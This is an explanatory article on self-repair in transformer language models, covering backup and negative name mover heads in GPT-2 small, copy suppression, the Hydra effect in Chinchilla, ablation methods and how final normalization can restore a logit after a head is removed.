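# Self-repair, backup pathways and redundant computation in transformers

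## Transformers, circuits and what an ablation measures

Self-repair occurs in transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots. When researchers switch off one part of such a model, later parts often change what they contribute, and the prediction suffers less than the size of the missing contribution would suggest. Self-repair matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what each part of a trained network does. One of the field's main methods is to switch off a part and measure how much the prediction worsens, and self-repair makes that measurement a poor guide to what the part had been doing.

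The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behavior through the network and found three components, which they called name mover heads, that copy the right name almost directly into the prediction. When they disabled all three at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" dropped by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reran the experiment and found a somewhat larger drop of about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29 logits (a scale explained below). In the same runs, eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had already labelled backups, roughly tripled their contribution to the right name, from 0.57 to 1.68.

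The attention heads that write the answer look nearly dispensable under ablation, the usual test. Understanding how this can happen requires some knowledge of how a transformer adds its components' outputs to produce an answer.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. In GPT-2 small, these vectors pass through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads running in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feedforward layer.

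Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head assigns weights to the positions up to that point, takes a weighted mix of what is stored there and adds the result at the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them can be studied separately. At the final "to" in the example, the name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (the neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix.

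Each kind of layer adds its output to the vector it started from, rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and stress that it does no processing of its own. Because the stream is a plain sum, we can calculate how much of the final total came from any head. Every later component takes that sum as its input, so removing an early term changes the input of everything after it, which makes self-repair possible.

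After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the embedding. Reading off a single term is called direct logit attribution.

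Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus that of a chosen wrong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes that this equals the difference between the two log probabilities, so it is easy to convert into a ratio of probabilities. A logit difference of 2.57 means that "Mary" is about 13 times as probable as "John", and a difference of 2.29 means about 10 times. On the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, the undamaged model averaged 3.56, a ratio of about 35.

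The rescaling step before the unembedding deserves more attention than it usually gets. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write it out for RMSNorm, a common version of the operation:

logits = (1/σ) × (sum of all component outputs) × G × W

Here σ is the root mean square of the numbers in the final residual stream (a measure of the stream's size), G is a learned gain and W is the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 uses an older version, LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean first and then divides by the standard deviation. As long as σ stays fixed, the logits are an exact sum of the components' separate contributions. But σ depends on the whole stream, so removing one component changes σ and therefore the contribution of every other component.

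### Direct effect and total effect

A component can contribute to the correct answer by raising the correct token's logit directly or by producing output that later components use. The direct effect is what the component's own output contributes to a logit with all other components held fixed, so it excludes the second route. The total effect is how much ablating the component changes the model's output when later components can respond.

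McGrath and colleagues give both a precise form by treating the network as a causal model, in which an experimenter can set any activation by hand. Let Y be the logit of interest. Then, for a component whose output the experimenter replaces:

- change through the direct path = Y(component replaced, all others reset to their original values) − Y(original run)
- total effect = Y(component replaced, everything after it recomputed) − Y(original run)

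The first line is the change caused by removing the direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and its replacement contributes nothing, the change through the direct path is −0.5.

Some components have no direct effect on a given prediction. A head that writes at the word "John" can affect the prediction made at the word "to" only through another attention head that carries the information across. Among the heads that write at the final position, those at the end of a chain of computation, such as the name movers, tend to have large direct effects, while the heads that feed them affect the prediction mostly through other heads.

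The total effect of removing a helpful component should be at least as large as its direct effect, unless later components compensate for the loss. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit for "Mary", and a later head uses the first one's output to add another 1. Deleting the first head should lower the logit by 3. If no later component used its output, deletion should lower the logit by 2. For the logit to fall by less than 2, something later in the network has to raise it more than before, or lower it less.

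McGrath and colleagues expected this when they measured both quantities, layer by layer, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For most prompts and layers, the effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, and the two hardly correlated outside the late layers. They named one part of this the Hydra effect, in which a later attention layer becomes more important after an earlier one is ablated.

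### What to put in the gap

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative, and the experimenter has to choose what.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues avoided it, arguing that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a built-in constant, so zeroing the head removes that constant along with the information. They also found the results noisy. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive method, because zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones into states they never normally enter. Its cut-down model needed more components to preserve performance under zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses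 zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over some reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the ablation would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is true of all those sentences and is half the solution to the task. They also averaged only within a sentence template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

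Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its actual output on some other input. The substitute is a value the component really produces, though any single one can be unusual. McGrath and colleagues therefore used 15 alternative prompts, and still report a large spread from one substitute to the next. Another option is "optimal ablation" (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*), which substitutes a constant chosen to harm the model as little as possible. All of these methods put a foreign value into an otherwise clean run, which is known as noising. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run.

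The choice of ablation method can affect how much self-repair an experimenter sees. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared resample, mean and zero ablation on one late head of Pythia-160M, a small open research model, at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor in the final normalization shrank in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. A smaller divisor magnifies all the remaining contributions. They also found that zeroing a head followed only by the final normalization sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been adding to that logit. There was no later head or MLP layer to compensate for the loss. They note that zero ablation is not always so extreme, but this result is a good reason to check which method produced a given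 self-repair figure.

### The self-repair formula

Rushing and Nanda turn the gap between the two effects into a number:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, when all downstream components can respond, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If no later component depended on the head and the normalization did not change, the two would be equal and self-repair would be zero.

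In their worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation replaces its output with one from unrelated text, whose direct effect is close to zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the network made up 0.3 of the 0.5 it lost. The table lists their example alongside other cases the formula allows.

| Head's direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair | Reading |
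|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the prediction improves |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Repair of a negative contribution |

In the two rows that end in −0.3, the meaning of the negative value depends on the sign of the head's original direct effect. Where the head had been helping, the negative value means that later components did worse without it, in addition to the loss of its own contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair. Where the head had been pushing the right token down, the negative value indicates compensation. Removing the head should have raised the logit by 0.5, but the rest of the network offset 0.3 of that increase.

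The figure is also a net value, equal to the summed changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, plus any effect of normalization. If a later head gains 0.4 and an MLP layer loses 0.4, the changes cancel and the formula returns zero, even though the network has changed considerably. The formula is also informative only for heads that have a direct effect to lose. For a head that only feeds other heads, ΔDE is near zero and self-repair is simply Δlogit, which does not show whether another head took over part of that function. Rushing and Nanda list the focus on direct effects as a strong limitation of their work.

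### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

Researchers usually run ablations to identify a circuit, which is a set of connected components claimed to produce a given behavior. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the "Mary and John" task has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Its main path consists of three of these classes. Duplicate token heads signal that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass that signal to the name movers, which reduces their attention to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary".

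Researchers test such a claim by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing the result with the full model. Faithfulness is how closely the two agree. Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside their circuit but left the MLP layers in place. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit reached 87% of the full model's performance.

Faithfulness is a weak standard when a model contains backup components. Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit that omits the backup heads and a class of heads that work against the right answer. Its score differed from the full model's by only 0.1, a smaller gap than the more complete circuit's, so choosing between the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have excluded the backup heads.

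Their toy example makes the problem plain. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, A and B, running in parallel, where either one is enough for the right answer. A alone is perfectly faithful. It is also half of the story, since the model uses both. Now remove A from each side of the comparison. The proposed circuit has nothing left and fails, while the model carries on with B. This is the idea behind completeness: a circuit should respond to the removal of its parts as the full model does. In symbols, with M for the model, C for the circuit and F for the average logit difference, the quantity

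|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K of components in C.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample instead of every set. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, their circuit stayed close to the model, but the naive circuit did not. However, when they built K one component at a time, always adding the one that widened the gap most, they found sets for which circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not make sense of most of them.

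Gong and colleagues use a less demanding test whose result is easier to interpret. They fix K as the three name movers, measure how much logit difference the circuit and the full model each lose without them, and take the gap between the two losses. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups. For the full documented circuit it was still 0.30, larger than the 0.28 that the full model lost when the name movers were removed.

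## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads late in their study, after tracing a route from the names in the sentence to the model's answer. The backups are at the end of that route, beside the name movers.

### How the model arrives at "Mary"

In the indirect object identification task, the model reads an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

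A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice and give the one that is left. The circuit does something close to this, with different heads active at different words. Heads are labeled by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

The process begins at the second "John", where duplicate token heads, such as 0.1 and 3.0, attend directly to the first "John". A second route gets the same information in two steps. Previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record at each word which word came before it, so the position of "went" contains information about "John". Induction heads, such as 5.5 and 6.9, then attend from the second "John" to that position. Both routes add a signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, along with where it first appeared.

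S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry this signal to the final "to", where it enters the queries of the name movers. A head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key at each available position to set its attention weights. By changing the queries, the signal makes the name movers attend less to "John".

The S-inhibition signal has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated them by feeding in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. Inverting the position part alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Inverting the identity part alone lowered it only to 1.77.

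The name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) are the last step in the route. Wang and colleagues found them with path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another sentence, but only along chosen paths. Here the other sentence had three unrelated names, and the paths ran from the head to the logits without passing through any other attention head. They then tested whether the heads copy names in general. When they simulated a name mover attending perfectly to a single name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

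Path patching also revealed two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. They too attend to the answer, "Mary", but they lower its logit.

### Removing the name movers

Most of the classes contain several heads that do the same job, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together to check that they had not missed any copies. The drop of only 5% surprised them. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, heads that had made small positive contributions had become the main contributors. The two negative heads pushed against "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7's contribution had switched sign.

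When the circuit was run alone, the compensation could more than make up for the loss of a head. With heads 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing head 9.6 as well raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

The list of eight backups depends partly on how Wang and colleagues classified heads and where they set the cutoff. They left out some S-inhibition heads that also contributed after the knockout, because those heads already had a label. From the remaining heads, they kept those whose effect exceeded 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. The resulting group is quite mixed.

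| Backup heads | Behavior in the undamaged model | Name movers in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Much like a name mover | None |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like a name mover | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | All three |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and favors that name | All three |
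| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | None |

(For 9.7, the paper's main text has the head copying the name, while its appendix has it writing negatively.)

The last column follows from the architecture. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and before name mover 10.0, so knocking out the name movers does not change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. Their measured contribution can still grow, because the final normalization changes and because later MLP layers, which path patching recomputes, may process the same output differently.

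Wang and colleagues did not know how the compensation worked, but guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

### Measuring the hand-off

Gong and colleagues' remeasurement shows where the compensation comes from. They applied direct logit attribution to every head before and after removing the name movers. The row for everything else gives the remainder, and the figures are rounded.

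| Contribution to the logit difference | Undamaged | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The model lost 2.52 logits of direct support for "Mary" and recovered all but 0.28. The eight backups supplied slightly less than half of the recovery. The rest came from heads not on the list, which as a group had reduced support for "Mary" and then stopped doing so.

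To test whether the backup heads' increased contributions matter to the output, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at the outputs they had produced in the undamaged model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 could not have changed anyway, so the other six must account for the whole loss.

The 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 in the table. Part of the rise may be rescaling by the final normalization, which freezing the heads does not undo. Later heads can also compensate for the freeze itself. Gong and colleagues checked the effect of normalization on a related measure, the growth in how much the output changes when a backup is ablated. When they held the normalization divisors at their original values, the backups kept about 81% of that growth.

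The 2022 list also omits some important heads. Gong and colleagues searched for heads whose removal has a larger effect once the name movers are removed, and only four of their top eight were documented backups. Freezing that set caused a drop of 0.90.

Removing whole groups gives the most striking result:

- removing the three name movers costs 0.28
- removing the eight backups costs 0.30
- removing all eleven costs 1.30

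Gong and colleagues report that the joint loss from ablating all eleven heads is 1.9 times the sum of the losses from ablating them one at a time, which is 0.67. It is about 2.2 times the sum of the losses from removing each of the two groups separately, which is 0.58. The effects of ablating random sets of the same size were roughly additive. So each group hides much of the other's importance. Even with all eleven heads ablated, about half of the logit difference remains, and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right.

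These numbers do not exactly match the 2022 ones because the protocols differ. Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with averages within a template and used all 15 templates. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero and used a single template, with 96 prompts for each of four random seeds. Their undamaged logit difference was also lower (2.57 against 3.56). Zeroing, which also removes a head's constant output, may explain part of the gap between an 11% drop and a 5% drop. The two groups also measure direct contributions differently, since path patching includes effects that pass through later MLP layers and direct logit attribution excludes them.

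The backup effect itself does not depend on zeroing, though. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests how well mechanistic estimates predict the results of interventions, reproduced the known backup behavior when it replaced heads' outputs at the final word with their averages over prompts from the same template.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out why the negative heads weaken. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text as well as on the name task, and found that it mostly does one thing:

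1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love", because the prediction is present in its query and matches the key at that word.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For about 85% of GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For about 96% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does on web text except these two behaviors, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

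In the name task, the name movers carry out step 1 by predicting "Mary". The negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, but not enough to change the answer. When an experimenter removes the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" weakens, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and subtract less from its logit. This doesn't require the network to detect damage, because the heads apply the same rule to a smaller input.

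McDougall and colleagues tested this link by replacing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using values from sentences with three unrelated names. Before the replacement, the negative heads attended more to "Mary" than to "John". Afterward, the gap between the two attention weights was just 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

To find out how much of the self-repair this explains, they took every attention head downstream of the name movers and measured how its contribution to the logit difference changed after the ablation. In symbols, if head c contributes x before the ablation and y after it, its share is

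(y − x) for head c ÷ sum of (y − x) over all downstream heads

The two negative heads together account for 39% of the repair done by attention heads. This figure excludes repair by MLP layers and normalization.

The 39% figure fits reasonably well with the 2026 measurements, in which the heads outside the name mover group gained 2.27 in total. 39% of that is about 0.89, which would be most of the 1.16 gained by the 133 unlisted heads, a group that includes both negative heads. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different protocols.

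Copy suppression does not explain why Wang and colleagues saw head 10.7's effect become positive, since the effect of a head that suppresses less should move toward zero. If the head still only suppresses, it must now lower "John" more than "Mary".

The negative heads can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 suppresses a prediction, it leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress. If 10.7 is ablated, 11.10 often suppresses the prediction instead, in the next layer. So compensation can also lower a token's logit, if the ablated head normally lowered it.

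### How the other backups respond

The heads on the 2022 list add to the answer after the knockout, so they need a different explanation. McDougall and colleagues looked for one in the weights. They multiplied the matrices that determine what a name mover writes by those that determine where a later head attends. The product shows how copying a name affects the later head's attention to that name. They computed it for 141 names and the heads in layers 10 and 11, and found that backups and negative heads react in opposite ways.

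| | When name movers copy "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit | Attend less, so lower it less |
| Backup heads | Attend to "Mary" less | Raises its logit | Attend more, so raise it more |

In the undamaged model, the backup heads can already copy names, but the name movers' output steers their attention away from the name that the name movers have just copied. Removing the name movers stops this inhibition. For example, Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6 puts an attention weight of 0.29 on the right name even in the undamaged model, but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference. Without the name movers, its contribution rises to 0.21.

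It is less clear what signal the backups respond to. Most do not seem to depend on the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "Mary", although name movers write this direction and copy suppression appears to detect it. When McDougall and colleagues added more of it to the queries, the negative heads attended more to "Mary", as expected, but the backups' attention did not fall as predicted. When the team removed that direction from the changes in the name movers' output and passed on only the rest, most backups responded about as much as before.

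So the backups must be reading something else that the name movers write. Even for head 10.7, the part of the signal outside the "Mary" direction mattered slightly more than the part along it. We know how the backups' attention shifts and what effects this has, but McDougall and colleagues did not identify the information that causes the shift.

### What "backup" should mean

The measurements support a weaker description of the backup heads than Wang and colleagues or Gong and colleagues give. Wang and colleagues introduce them as heads that copy names only when the name movers are ablated, and Gong and colleagues call them dormant.

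The backups already contribute 0.57 in the undamaged model, more than a fifth of what the name movers provide. Removing the eight backups alone causes a drop of 0.30, slightly more than removing the three name movers does. Those two ablation results alone are not enough to tell which group is backing up the other. The name movers are labeled as such because they write far more of the answer directly.

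The backups also seem to receive much the same upstream signals as the name movers. Gong and colleagues found that in the undamaged model, the documented backups put an average attention weight of 0.19 on the right name, compared with 0.03 for other heads. They also attend more to the right name than to the repeated one, which suggests that the S-inhibition signal reaches them too. The size of their output correlates positively with that of the name movers. When heads are ranked by this correlation, a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time. Some of that reflects depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers alone, the figure is 78%.

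Some of the backups can even be found without damaging the model. Gong and colleagues collected heads that attend to the right name at the final word and whose weights copy names. The three that contributed most to the answer were the three name movers. After also leaving out heads that contributed nearly as much, they had five weak contributors, of which three were on the 2022 list and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were not. When they then removed the name movers, the five heads' direct contribution rose by 0.187 on average, against 0.047 for comparable heads. The knockout therefore reveals a group of name-copying heads that already existed, with most of the output coming from the three strongest.

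The response is gradual, too. Instead of removing the name movers outright, Gong and colleagues scaled their output down in steps of a quarter and measured how much the logit difference fell when they ablated a backup as well. The average loss per backup rose almost in a straight line:

| Share of name mover output removed | Further loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
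| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The results show no jump of the kind that a reserve system switching on at failure would produce. The size of the backups' output also grew by only 15% at full removal, although their combined contribution to the correct name roughly tripled in the main experiment. Most of the change must therefore be in what these heads write, which is consistent with a shift of attention toward "Mary".

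*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and argues that the coupling is a constant opposition already present in the undamaged model. On this task it counts seven heads as counterweights, meaning that their support for the answer rises as the signal from earlier components falls.

The labels also describe what heads do on only one task. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified heads by their weights alone. It confirmed that the three name movers copy names and the two negative heads suppress them, but also found that each of the five implements many other relations. A head's role on sentences about Mary and John is a small part of what it does, and the same is presumably true of backup heads.

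"Backup" is therefore best used as a relative term. A head is a backup for a given set of heads on a given task if its contribution grows when that set is removed. By this definition, head 9.0 can qualify without changing its output, and so can head 10.7, which normally pushes against the right answer.

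## The Hydra effect and how later layers compensate

Backup heads had been found in only one small model, on one kind of sentence, so they might have been a quirk of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused them, which would make compensation a side effect of one training technique. McGrath and colleagues then found compensation on a different task in DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, a model more than 50 times larger. Chinchilla was trained without any dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

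### Ablating whole layers

The prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements built to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt names a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". McGrath and colleagues ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt. They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, and subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary so that a shift common to every token would not count.

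For each prompt and each layer, they did the following:

1. Run the undamaged model and record every layer's direct effect on the top token's logit.
2. Replace the chosen layer's output with its output on another prompt from the collection, and let everything after it recompute.
3. Record every layer's direct effect again.
4. Repeat with 15 alternative prompts and average the results.

Ablating a layer cannot change the layers before it, and the ablated layer's own direct effect falls to about zero on average. Any other difference between steps 1 and 3 is therefore a response by a later layer.

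In their first examples, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers with large direct effects. When they ablated layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the contributions of the remaining attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, since sometimes only one later layer compensates and the model still performs worse on average.

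The MLP layers responded differently. In the undamaged model, many of the late ones lowered the top token's logit. After the ablation they lowered it less, though the pattern across layers was much the same. The more strongly an attention layer raises a token's logit, the more strongly later MLP layers lower it. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small do much the same thing through copy suppression.

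### A toy model of erasure and self-repair

To separate the two responses, McGrath and colleagues use a very small causal model. An input u sets the value of a component x, so that normally x = u. The output is

y = x + f(x, u)

Here x stands for what the component contributes directly, and f for what later components add after reading both x and the input. Ablation sets x to zero. The problem is to find an f that leaves y unchanged when this happens, so that the total effect of the ablation is zero. They give two solutions:

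- erasure: f = −x
- self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With u = 2, the numbers are as follows.

| | f before ablation | y before | f after ablation | y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An experimenter who looked only at y would see no change in either row, even though the rows call for opposite conclusions about the component. Under erasure, none of the component's contribution reached the output, so the ablation result is correct and the direct effect of 2 is misleading. Under self-repair, the component did produce the output, but ablation misses this because something else produces it once the component is removed.

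McGrath and colleagues use "self-repair" here only for the second case. The formula that Rushing and Nanda later introduced counts both. In their example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. If an experimenter zeroes the early component, the later one may stop subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The formula counts 0.7x as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the early one's role. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

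The self-repair solution doesn't require a damage detector that switches f from 0 to u as soon as x departs from its normal value. The smooth rule f = u − x also gives 0 when the component is intact and u when it is gone, and it works better for partial damage. If u = 2 and x drops to 1, the smooth rule keeps y at 2, while the switch overshoots to 3. The smooth rule is equivalent to erasure plus a steady contribution of u from elsewhere. An experiment that compares only the intact component with its complete replacement cannot distinguish these rules, so *Every Ablation Is a Dose* varies the strength of the intervention.

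### How much the later layers restore

The first examples were, in the words of McGrath and colleagues, "largely anecdotal". They therefore extended the measurement to every possible layer ablation on all 1,209 prompts, and added up the response each time:

compensation = sum of changes in later attention layers' direct effects + sum of changes in later MLP layers' direct effects

For each ablated layer, they then fitted a straight line across the prompts, relating the layer's original direct effect to the compensation after its removal. The slope shows how much of the direct effect comes back, and the explained variance shows how predictable the compensation is across prompts. A layer could have a low slope and a high explained variance if later layers reliably restored a small fraction of its contribution.

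Compensation was strongly related to a layer's direct effect only in the middle and later-middle layers. Ablating an early layer does a lot of damage, but almost all of it is indirect, so there is little direct effect to compensate for. At the end of the network, few layers remain to compensate. Between these extremes, attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit where the effects were strongest. At that rate, removing a layer that added 2 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by about 0.6.

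Compensation was most predictable when layer 23 of 32 was ablated, where the fitted line accounted for 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete on average.

The source of the compensation also shifted with depth. When the ablated layer was early, changes in later attention layers contributed considerably more than changes in MLP layers. By layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less. This reduced erasure was the most regular form of compensation in the study. McGrath and colleagues credit the 92% to the Hydra effect, but in their own breakdown, very little of it came from attention layers growing in importance.

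McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers, so they could not tell which heads or neurons responded. They also measured only the effect on one logit, but the attention layer whose effect grows may also replace other information that the missing layer would have passed on. They note that finding out whether it does would take experiments with several ablations at once.

### Single heads on ordinary text

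Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads, using ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. The text came from The Pile, the large, mixed dataset used to train the Pythia models. They tested several Pythia models, GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B, all from 2023 or earlier. They resample-ablated one head at a time and calculated its self-repair, generally over 1 million tokens for the GPT-2 and Pythia models.

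For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablation had a smaller effect than the head's average direct effect implied. But an average over all text is not very informative, because most heads contribute substantially on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens by each head's direct effect and looked at the top 2%. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across model families and sizes.

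The formula measures only the repair of direct effects, so it doesn't show that self-repair is mainly a property of later layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* similarly argues that earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers because direct logit attribution becomes less reliable further from the output.

The repair was also partial and very uneven. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four selected heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but the amount varied immensely between tokens, from far less than the head's direct effect to more than it. When the repair was larger than the direct effect, removing a head that had been supporting the correct token raised that token's logit.

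Rushing and Nanda found that two other heads, 23.1 and 20.14, showed no clear relationship between what the head contributed and the effect of removing it. Head 20.14 is the more interesting one because it has substantial direct effects. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later changes in the model may repair its removal almost completely. This would fit the result, since the measured losses would be scattered around zero however much the head had contributed.

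McGrath and colleagues had already found a poor correlation between direct effects and ablation results. Rushing and Nanda found that smaller ablations did not give cleaner results, although they had thought that removing a whole layer might be too drastic. They reject any simple rule, such as that the network repairs 70% of every late head's direct effect. The 70% from Chinchilla can still stand as an average for certain layers on factual prompts, but one can't divide the measured effect of removing a head by 0.3 and expect to recover the head's true contribution.

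In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after a last-layer head. The unembedding is a fixed matrix, so this result pointed to the normalization as a source of self-repair, which was not the original focus of either paper.

### How normalization restores a logit

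The final normalization divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Call this divisor S before the ablation and S′ after it. With the new divisor, the original stream, including the head's original output, would give a logit S/S′ times as large. The ablation also changes the head's output, and the normalization divides that change by S′ too. Adding the two parts and subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

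Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the old divisor. The formula assumes that no other component comes between the head and the normalization, as in the last layer of Pythia.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

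The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the head's contribution, even though no later component behaved differently. A 2% change in the divisor is enough because it rescales the entire logit, which is 30 times as large as the head's contribution.

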